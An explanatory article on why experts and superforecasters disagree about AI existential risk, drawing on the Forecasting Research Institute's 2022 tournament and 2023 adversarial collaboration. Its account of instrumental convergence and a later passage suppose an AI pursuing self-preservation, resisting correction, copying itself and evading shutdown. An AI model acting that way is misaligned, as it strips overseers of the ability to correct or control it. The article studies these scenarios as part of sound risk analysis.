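# Philosophical and empirical sources of disagreement about AI existential risk

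## What would make a disagreement about AI risk philosophical rather than empirical?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The cause might be misuse, an accident, or a system that pursues its own goals. Philosophers and computer scientists debated this possibility long before today's systems existed, and many now state their view as a single probability, known informally as "P(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0% for Yann LeCun and about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. There is no standard method for producing these figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes each as one person's judgement about events that have never happened, so there is no past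 frequency to check it against.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two sides of this dispute for an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together after agreeing on what evidence would change each other's minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that after eight weeks the median member of the "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the median member of the "skeptic" group put it at 0.12%.

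Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within a few years. The other two, and all eleven members of the concerned group, were domain experts recruited for their knowledge of a field such as AI, biology or existential risk. The organisers chose the two groups for their disagreement, so the gap between them is not an estimate of how far apart informed people are in general, but it is a good case for examining the disagreement closely.

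The study defined "existential catastrophe" as either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, in which for at least a million years the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. No one would survive to record an extinction, and no one could live long enough to confirm that a collapse had lasted a million years. Whether such a catastrophe will happen is a factual question, but a forecaster alive in 2100 could confirm only that the answer is "no".

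### What a crux is

The way to analyze such a dispute is to look for its cruxes. *Double Crux*, an essay on a technique for handling disagreements, defines a crux as a belief that, if it changed, would change another belief. Suppose someone thinks that schoolchildren should wear uniforms because uniforms hide class differences. The claim about class is a crux if learning that it was false would be enough to change that person's mind about uniforms. If an opponent's view depends on the same claim being false, the two can stop arguing about uniforms and find out whether uniforms hide class differences.

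Most people weigh many considerations in judging AI risk, so a single discovery would shift their estimate rather than overturn their view. In a dispute about probabilities, then, a crux is a question whose answer people expect to change their estimate, and some cruxes are stronger than others. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish cruxes from "red flags", events that would alarm everyone but that hardly anyone expects. A good crux needs both a large effect on people's estimates and a real chance of happening.

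Conditional forecasts reveal cruxes. The organisers asked participants how likely catastrophe by 2100 would be if some event had occurred by 2030. Take two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, who disagree about whether, by 2030, AI will write code that improves itself. Both would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it does and 1% if it does not. Ada thinks the event is 80% likely and Ben thinks it is 5% likely, so Ada's overall risk estimate is about 24% and Ben's is about 2.5%. This gap comes entirely from their forecasts of one event, though it may look like a difference in philosophy. Once they learn whether the event happened, they will agree on the risk.

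In a different case, Ada and Ben agree that the event is as likely as not, but Ada would put the risk at 24% and Ben at 2.5% whether or not it happens. Self-improving code is then not a crux for either of them, and their disagreement comes from something else.

An empirical crux is one that an observation could settle, now or in the future. A philosophical crux concerns concepts, values or standards of evidence, and it can remain when two people agree on all the observable facts. The first Ada and Ben had an empirical crux. We can't yet classify the second pair's disagreement, because they may differ over some other event that nobody has asked them about.

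### Where the disagreement could come from

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed: that they did not understand each other, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things later, and that they had different worldviews, meaning general starting assumptions about how the world changes and which kinds of reasoning to trust. Disagreement over concepts and values is a further source, worth treating separately because it requires a different test.

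Misunderstanding is the most hopeful explanation for the disagreement. After the Institute's earlier tournament in 2022, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never understood the arguments for AI risk, and others that the experts had talked too long among themselves. Researchers can test this explanation by giving both sides time and good opponents, and having each state the other's case. If misunderstanding was the obstacle, estimates should converge as understanding improves. Consistent with this explanation, Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the surveyed AI experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least worried. But a survey cannot establish whether familiarity causes worry, because people who find the worry convincing have more reason to study it.

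People can also misunderstand one another's words. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) shows that both critics and proponents switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk, sometimes within one article. Some philosophers count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, while much of the AI debate concerns only extinction. To test whether a disagreement depends on definitions, one can fix a definition, ask again, and then vary it. When the organisers of the 2023 study asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median was 1%, about eight times their earlier figure, and the other group's was 32%. The wording affected the skeptics' answers, but a large gap remained.

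Different expectations about the next few years would show up in conditional forecasts, as they did with Ada and Ben. A negative result is not conclusive, because the strongest question may be one that nobody asked, or several events may matter only in combination. Low estimates also limit how important any one question can look. Someone whose estimate is 0.1%, for example, cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% belief already accounts for the full 0.1%.

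Two people may instead agree about 2030 but disagree about 2060. Asking them for dates and for estimates over a longer period can reveal this. If both expect much the same dangers but disagree about whether these will arrive in decades or centuries, their estimates should be closer for the next thousand years than for the rest of this century. This kind of disagreement is still empirical, but it can look philosophical because it takes a long time to resolve, and no evidence that arrives in the meantime changes either person's view much.

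Standards of evidence are harder to isolate. The usual case for AI risk is a chain of reasoning, and one link in it is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means. Whatever a system is for, it can do less of it once someone has switched it off, so self-preservation serves nearly any goal; more resources serve nearly any goal too. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the chain roughly as follows:

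1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do.
2. The AI will probably adopt instrumental goals such as self-preservation, whatever its final goal.
3. Its abilities may grow far past human ones as it improves itself.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists.
5. By then it is too capable for them to regain control.

Small differences at each step of such a chain compound quickly. Suppose a person assigns each of the five steps a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold, and multiplies them. At 72.5% a step the product is 20%, and at 26% a step it is 0.12%. Nobody in the study reasoned quite so mechanically, but the example shows how final estimates can differ by a factor of more than 160 when the probabilities at each step differ by a factor of less than three. A person's estimate can therefore depend heavily on how they treat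 long arguments in general. The skeptics tended to doubt that arguments with many steps are useful for forecasting at all, and the concerned group gave them more weight.

The groups also began from different reference classes, the sets of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. Skeptics leaned on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Their opponents pointed to what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. To find out whether such habits of reasoning drive the dispute, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for people who agree about most developments in AI but still disagree about the risk. This test is weak because the remaining disagreement could also come from a forecast the researchers overlooked. A more direct test would check whether people who discount long arguments about AI risk also discount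 long arguments in fields unrelated to AI.

A disagreement about AI risk is partly conceptual when a premise depends on what a word means. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the risk at 99%, likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. If "control" means a guarantee against every failure forever, hardly anyone would claim that it is possible. LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, means countermeasures that improve as problems appear. The two would disagree somewhat less if they agreed on one meaning and forecast whether that kind of control will be achieved.

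Two people who value human survival differently should not, for that reason alone, assign different probabilities to human extinction. When a question has a fixed definition, a difference in values can affect the answer only indirectly, for instance through wishful thinking or through what a person has cared enough to study. Values have much more to do with what people want done. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) observe in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that researchers differ in priorities independently of the probability they give to catastrophe. Some want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while others put first those who already bear the heaviest burdens. A disagreement is about values if people who accept the same forecasts would still differ on whether the outcome is bad, or how bad. A few participants in the 2023 study did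 not think it would necessarily be bad if AI replaced humans as the main force shaping the future.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) provide some evidence on how often each kind of premise divides people. They used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared about 7,500 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. They looked for root disagreements, which are those that don't merely follow from another disagreement in the same pair. Of these, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about value judgements. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether a failure could be repaired.

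That is fair evidence against a clash of values, at least among guests on one podcast and in the reasons they chose to give. It is much weaker evidence that the dispute is empirical, because "an advanced AI would resist correction" counts as a causal claim whether the speaker bases it on an experiment or an argument.

### Why the border is blurred

How much weight a theoretical argument deserves is a philosophical question, because it concerns standards of evidence, but how often such arguments have been right is an empirical one. One concerned participant, under the alias Stella, summed up the skeptics' case by saying that long lines of reasoning without direct evidence are, as a reference class, "often wrong". A historian could test this by collecting old arguments of this type about new technologies and counting how many proved right. But the historian would first have to decide which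 arguments to include, and that decision is not purely empirical. For example, a skeptic in the study cited Y2K, the feared failure of computers at the turn of the millennium, as a warning against theories of doom. Another reader might exclude it because programmers did a great deal of work to prevent the failure.

Disagreement about whose forecasts to trust is also partly empirical and partly philosophical. Most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions with horizons of up to two years. In one large forecasting competition, the average question was open for 214 days. Whether that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100 is an empirical question that nobody has answered, so for now people rely on their general views about expertise.

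Observations also need interpreting, and an event can leave two people disagreeing more about the risk even when they agree on what happened. Rosenberg and colleagues asked 22 participants what they would conclude if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said that such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight that it would lower the risk, and four that it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was coming.

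### What could settle each kind of dispute

Identifying the kind of disagreement matters because each kind has a different remedy. Koçak and colleagues match disputes over facts with data collection, disputes over beliefs about how things work with critical tests, disputes over definitions with translation, and disputes over values with bargaining. Waiting is enough to settle disagreements over forecasts about 2030. It would also settle those about 2080, but if the concerned group is right, the catastrophe will have happened by the time the disagreement is settled.

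Arguing helps most when people have misunderstood each other, and organised efforts to do it have had modest results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had collaborated with their opponents. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Philosophical work is most likely to help with disagreements about standards, namely when a long argument deserves belief and which past cases resemble AI.

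Testing can sometimes bring people closer on AI risk without resolving their philosophical disagreement. The skeptics in the 2023 study did not find theoretical arguments persuasive, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would shift their views. Two people who never agree on how far to trust the argument for instrumental convergence may still agree that a system is dangerous if they see it copy itself to other machines and evade shutdown.

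People can also make some decisions without agreeing on the probability. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to an editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed fears about AI as fearmongering, argues that the bar for taking a concern seriously should be low when the stakes are this high. A person can accept that claim about when to act at almost any estimate of the risk. One of the skeptics, under the alias Gus, told the other side that his group considered a 1% risk high.

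## What did the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament find?

The 2023 study followed up a puzzle from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. In the tournament, superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The Institute advertised on blogs and Twitter, contacted university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and picked the experts from several hundred applicants. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run dangers generally.

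The participants were not a random sample, although they were not chosen for their disagreement as those in 2023 were. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. A gap between the groups could therefore come from what the experts had learned or from whatever drew them to the subject.

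### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 59 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2050 or 2100. Participants forecast alone at first and then in teams. Superforecasters and experts argued with each other only in the later stages. Each team summarized the arguments behind its members' higher and lower forecasts.

The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasion. Persuasion was fairly simple to reward, because they could give prizes for written reasons that helped other people forecast better. For questions that would resolve within a few years, they could also score forecasts against the outcomes. They could not do that for questions about 2100, and no one would be alive to receive a prize for correctly forecasting extinction.

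Even a long wait would reveal little about whose forecasts of extinction were better. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 3% and another at 0.38%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a 97% chance and the second gave it 99.62%, so the outcome favours the second by a factor of only 1.03. Scott Alexander, writing about the tournament on his blog Astral Codex Ten, thought that everyone taking part was smart enough to see this. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

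For every date after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring as a substitute for scoring forecasts against actual outcomes. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. If a participant puts AI extinction at 10% but expects the superforecasters to say 0.5% and the experts to say 4%, her score depends on how close those two predictions are to the groups' actual forecasts. Her own 10% does not affect her score. The hope is that predicting the judgement of careful people requires much the same work as judging the question well. But participants can score well by predicting the groups' forecasts accurately, even if those forecasts are wrong.

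In both groups, participants who scored well at this gave lower estimates of the risk. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, the five AI experts in the top fifth of scorers gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The sixteen superforecasters in the top fifth gave a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters.

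The lower figures deserve more weight if people who are better at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate about the distant future, but nobody knows whether they are. Superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar suggests that this may be because they are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Five experts are also very few to draw a conclusion from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate on short-run questions, so those results don't favour either side.

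### How far apart the groups were

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Its threshold for catastrophe is much lower than the 2023 study's threshold for existential catastrophe. An AI disaster that killed a billion people in a year would meet the tournament's definition, but it would not meet the 2023 study's if civilisation recovered. Even so, Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history clearly meets the tournament's definition. By his figures, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

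For all causes together, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' medians as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. On AI alone, the medians that Hadshar reports for AI experts and superforecasters were these:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
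| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100. Disagreement about timing would produce this pattern. But the 2030 ratio is the least reliable of the three, because it depends on the superforecasters' median of one in a million, and few people have practice distinguishing a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance.

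The AI experts' median forecasts for 2100 are nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and nearly eight times for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that superforecasters thought about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction and AI experts about 25%. These percentages are rough, because a group's median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Still, most of the disagreement about extinction comes from disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

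The teams spent a good deal of effort on whether an AI could kill everyone. Those who doubted it pointed to the two million people in the Sahara and the roughly ten thousand who live in uncontacted tribes. One team compared these people to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat to it. Others replied that an AI could kill people as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, or by cooling the planet so that computers run better. These arguments mainly concern whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction, and the groups were not very far apart on that question.

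The larger difference must come from earlier steps, which the teams also argued about. Some participants doubted that larger versions of existing systems would ever become generally intelligent, and noted that enthusiasts had promised this before. Others were struck by how many abilities recent systems had developed without anyone programming them. Participants also disagreed about how people would behave. The less worried expected governments to regulate AI and operators to keep it away from critical systems, because handing over control would look too risky. The more worried thought people would hand over control anyway because it would be so much more efficient.

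### Nuclear and biological risk

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI. But they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons.

The experts' median for nuclear extinction was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters'. The two groups therefore disagreed proportionally almost as much about nuclear extinction as about AI extinction. The gap in percentage points was much larger for AI (2.6 points, compared with 0.5), and *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al. 2023), the report on the tournament, describes the disagreement about AI as the largest of all. The similar proportions are a reason not to explain the AI gap only by facts about AI. Participants who gave high estimates for one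 danger also tended to give high estimates for others, which could reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, or which people choose to work on such dangers.

The biological figures are less comparable because the organisers asked about catastrophe and extinction from disease only once, in a survey after the tournament. They did so because the Institute's funders worried that a debate about engineered diseases would spread dangerous information. The superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 and a 1% chance of one from natural pathogens. For extinction, they gave 0.01% and 0.0018% respectively, together about a thirtieth of their figure for extinction from AI.

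The groups were closer on natural plagues, for which history offers some guide. Alexander cites a question on which the experts gave 8% and the superforecasters 4%, when the record of past centuries would suggest about 20% before allowing for better medicine. The groups also made similar forecasts about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. He concludes that neither group was incompetent, and that they disagreed about things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and dangerous AI. Differences in knowledge and in standards of evidence can matter more when there is no historical record. When there is one, even a forecaster who knows nothing about a disease can look up how often it has spread.

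Despite the gap in their probabilities, both groups usually made AI their top priority. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The organisers also asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. On this question the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second, but only in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI deserved less money than nuclear risk in total but was more underfunded at the time.

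### How little anyone moved

The organisers designed the tournament to produce agreement, but it produced very little, even though participants exchanged millions of words. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the results, reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, superforecasters and experts often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction, which helped to prompt the 2023 study. The two groups differed little or not at all on how well AI would do by 2030 on three standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. They differed more on when an AI would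 pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, with a median of 2060 for superforecasters and 2045 for experts.

In an account of the tournament that Alexander quotes, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, offered a reason why agreement about test scores did not lead to wider agreement. He suggested that some participants saw a high score as a sign of growing general intelligence, while others thought it showed only that engineers had tuned a system to a narrow task. If he is right, waiting for the scores would not have done much to resolve the disagreement. It might help to ask for forecasts of what AI systems will do outside tests and whether people will trust them with important work.

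In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI here meant AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, or that transforms the world as much as that would. The median among the 78 superforecasters who answered was 1%, up from the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction caused by AI without the assumption. Among the AI experts who answered, a little over twenty of them, the median rose from 2% to 6%.

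These increases may overstate how much AGI matters to the forecasts. In the wording that Hadshar quotes, the later question did not specify that AI had to cause human extinction, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%. Comparing the groups with each other is safer because both answered the same question. With AGI assumed, the experts' figure for 2100 was six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without that assumption, so disagreement about whether AGI will arrive explains only a small part of the gap. When the survey extended the deadline to 2200, the experts' median was 7% and the superforecasters' was 3%, so most of the remaining gap closed. This suggests that the groups differed more about how soon after AGI a disaster might come than about whether one could.

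### The first objections

Some early critics questioned whether the numbers meant much. Alongside the tournament, the Institute surveyed college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. When respondents gave the risk of human extinction as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When they gave it as odds, with examples of rare events for comparison, the median was about 1 in 15 million. The tournament's background material on AI also listed earlier estimates, most of them at or near 5%, which might have pulled the experts' answers towards that figure. Experienced forecasters are probably less suggestible than the public, but the organisers did not try both versions of the question on the tournament's participants. Suggestibility could explain part of the gap between the two groups only if they were suggestible to different degrees, or if the experts gave more weight to the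 figures they were shown.

Alexander concluded that bad incentives could not explain the result, since most of the money depended on giving persuasive reasons, forecasting nearer events and guessing other people's forecasts. He was more sympathetic to the complaint that participants had not engaged much with the arguments. He thought many of them had hardly seen the arguments that AI could cause extinction before, and that some of the "AI experts" might have worked on robot arms. A couple of months of discussion, split among many other questions, would not in his view be enough for even a clever newcomer. He still accepted that the disagreement was real, and he lowered his own estimate of the chance of AI extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%.

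McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His one clear success was with a man who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected the man had similar doubts that they never discussed.

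The tournament's records only partly support this. The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading universities and companies, and as a group they had spent far more time on existential risk than the superforecasters had. McCluskey also saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants. But the 32 AI specialists were spread thinly across many teams, and one team's summary, which Hadshar reproduces, refers to "the team's AI expert" in the singular. In a team like that, the case for AI risk could depend on how well one person argued it and how long that person stayed. A participant on the other side complained instead that most of the worried people he met understood machine learning only superficially and had not dealt with serious criticism of their view, and both men may have been right about their own teams.

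About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Other participants remembered effort fading over the months, and one pointed out that posting in the discussions was no longer required by the time the two groups met. This makes the lack of movement harder to interpret. The AI medians cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they seem to include the last forecasts of people who had already dropped out. People who left before the debate could not be persuaded by it, so a median that counts them will show less movement than took place among those who stayed.

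Participants also criticised the format. Damien Laird said that he had often changed his mind in good conversations but could not recall doing so in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. Throughout the tournament, he wanted to set up calls and question people about their assumptions. McCluskey also blamed the number of questions. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more, but he would rather have spent the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

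More of the same discussion might not have helped, since McCluskey also thought it had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. The tournament's data cannot show what would have happened if a few well-informed people from each side had talked face to face only about AI. The Institute tried something close to that in 2023.

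## Did the two sides disagree because they misunderstood each other?

The 2023 study addressed most of the complaints about the tournament because it covered only AI and its participants talked on video calls as well as in writing.

### Who took part

The organisers drew all eleven skeptics from the tournament. Each had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with careful reasoning and a cooperative manner. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted people who would probably put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10% and could explain why. They began with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists at research organisations such as Epoch and Rethink Priorities. Several people in this group had good public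 records as short-term forecasters.

Open Philanthropy influenced the choice of participants, and its staff also recommended background reading for the skeptics, including *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's founders. This helps in testing whether misunderstanding caused the disagreement, because it is hard to claim that the skeptics were given only a weak version of the case for worry. But they were given the version that one foundation's staff thought best, and Rosenberg and colleagues describe no matching reading list for the concerned group.

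Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, where they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls and stepped in on the forum when exchanges became combative. Most of the skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with outside experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

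The organisers asked for between three and ten hours a week and paid for up to ten. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the concerned group spent 31. The extra reading and expert sessions explain some of the difference, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and written reasons. The study is therefore a better test of whether the skeptics had failed to understand the case for worry than of whether the concerned group had failed to understand the case against it.

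### How the forecasts changed

At the start of the project, participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and they could revise their forecasts until the project ended.

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
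| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The lowest starting figure was a typing error. By the end, the most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned group were only 0.4 percentage points apart. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they did not clearly move towards the concerned group.

Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the political and public response to AI. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and governments were beginning to discuss regulation. One participant went from 60% to 30%, which accounts for more than half of the fall in the group's mean. This person cited a shift in public awareness that had culminated in a statement by leading figures in AI that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.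 Another went from 21% to 18% because they now expected some regulation from the European Union and the United States, which their first estimate had left out.

The third went from 25% to 20% because the relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. This participant's forecast was the group's median at both the start and the end. If it had stayed at 25%, the median would have too, whatever the other five had done. The median's five-point fall therefore came entirely from one person's interpretation of the news, rather than from the discussion.

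Of the remaining three, one gave no reason. Another found evidence that other human species had fared less badly after *Homo sapiens* arrived than the participant had thought. The third went from 65% to 55% and did credit the forum discussions, along with making many quick forecasts. This participant had put more weight on futures in which AI takes over but humans survive, at least for a while, so the change was mainly about what would follow a takeover rather than how likely one is.

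Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected the typing error and one made no change. Some gave reasons closer to the other side's arguments. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering a dangerous period in which AIs would be gaining control but would not yet be clearly superior to humans, and the possibility of an AI having no connection with humans at all. Another raised their estimate of the risk from instrumental convergence after a conversation about it, but later reconsidered how many steps a catastrophe would need and ended with a lower forecast than they started with.

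On a call, a skeptic with one of the lowest forecasts estimated about a 50% chance of changing their mind in the next seven years, almost certainly towards a higher forecast. Someone who expects to raise an estimate later has a reason to raise it now, and the skeptic multiplied the forecast by ten. Another participant had misread the question, focusing so much on the requirement that a collapse last a million years that they overlooked collapses that would merely begin before 2100.

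Discussion therefore changed some skeptics' estimates, a few by a factor of two or more, but these changes were tiny compared with the gap between the groups.

### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end of the project, the organisers asked every participant for each side's three best arguments. They then compared what people wrote about their own side with what their opponents wrote about it.

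Many of the two sides' answers match closely. Gus, a skeptic, objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence". Pascal, from the concerned group, said skeptics argue that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a probability. James, a skeptic, wrote that extinction is very hard to bring about. Zoe, from the concerned group, also said that killing everyone is very hard, and added that an AI would probably have to want to do it.

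The skeptics could describe the other side's views too. Riley, from the concerned group, described strong economic, political and academic incentives to develop AI whether or not anyone has solved the problem of aligning it with human intentions. Kim, a skeptic, summarized this as "Even if humans could deploy AGI safely, they won't (because they aren't)". Blake, another skeptic, imitated the other side so thoroughly that he accused his own team of "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence.

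The skeptics' list also leaves out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that human survival would need many things to go right. This omission, which a commenter noticed in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, may matter. Only one concerned participant, Yael, is quoted making this point in the survey, so the skeptics may have thought it was not one of their opponents' main arguments. But others had argued for it during the project. Teshi called the skeptics' way of reasoning "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure". A skeptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiplies their probabilities and gets a small chance of extinction, while someone like Teshi lists the things that must go right for humanity to live, multiplies those and gets a small chance of survival.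 A person could understand every item on both of these lists and still have no reason to start from one rather than the other.

The skeptics also listed the argument that people should take precautions against extreme dangers, even unlikely ones. The concerned group hardly used this argument, and a skeptic can accept it completely and still forecast 0.1%.

Two of the six main arguments the skeptics listed have no heading of their own in the concerned group's summary. One is that there is too little evidence that AIs would want to harm large numbers of people, and the other is that 2100 is too soon. Individual answers did touch on both. Quentin, for example, thought the skeptics' most interesting point was how long it might take to integrate AI into the economy.

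The organisers used their own judgement to decide how well the answers matched, and did not score them. A stricter test would remove the names, mix the two sets of answers, and ask skeptics which descriptions of their view were written by skeptics. If they could not tell, the concerned group would have shown that it could describe the skeptics' view convincingly. Even then, participants who had spent eight weeks on the same forum might repeat familiar phrases without understanding why anyone found them persuasive.

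The organisers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but did not ask directly whether that group had understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied, while in the concerned group six were satisfied and three were not. Some participants added that their opponents had misunderstood their arguments or had the facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" when they present these results and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is the better description, because the test shows that most participants knew what their opponents believed but shows much less about whether they could follow their opponents' reasoning.

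### Knowing a view without seeing how it fits together

A call between Wesley, who was concerned about AI risk, and Blake shows how much these two kinds of understanding can differ. Wesley compared humanity to the driver of a car whose engine keeps getting more powerful and whose brakes do not work. The driver has not crashed yet, but Wesley thought it would be foolish to conclude that there will be no crash. Blake partly accepted the comparison and said a crash would not be surprising, but thought that forecasting extinction by 2100 was like forecasting that the car will crash within one particular tenth of a mile.

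Wesley then tried to find out which step Blake doubted. Blake thought that AI might become powerful enough to cause extinction, that existing safeguards did not look sufficient, and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley could repeat each of these beliefs but could not see how anyone who held them arrived at one chance in a thousand.

It is consistent to expect safeguards to fail and still think extinction by 2100 is very unlikely. Suppose that safeguards are certain to fail, but that extinction by 2100 also requires four other things, such as an AI that wants to kill everyone and a human response that comes too late. If each has an 18% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 0.1%. The moderator similarly suggested that Blake gave a lot of probability to possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why people should turn out fine in 99% of the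 futures nobody had predicted. Blake called the search for a crux "a little like pinning jello to the wall". By the end of the call, they had found that they disagreed about whether a complicated world makes humanity safer, and neither had given the other much reason to change sides.

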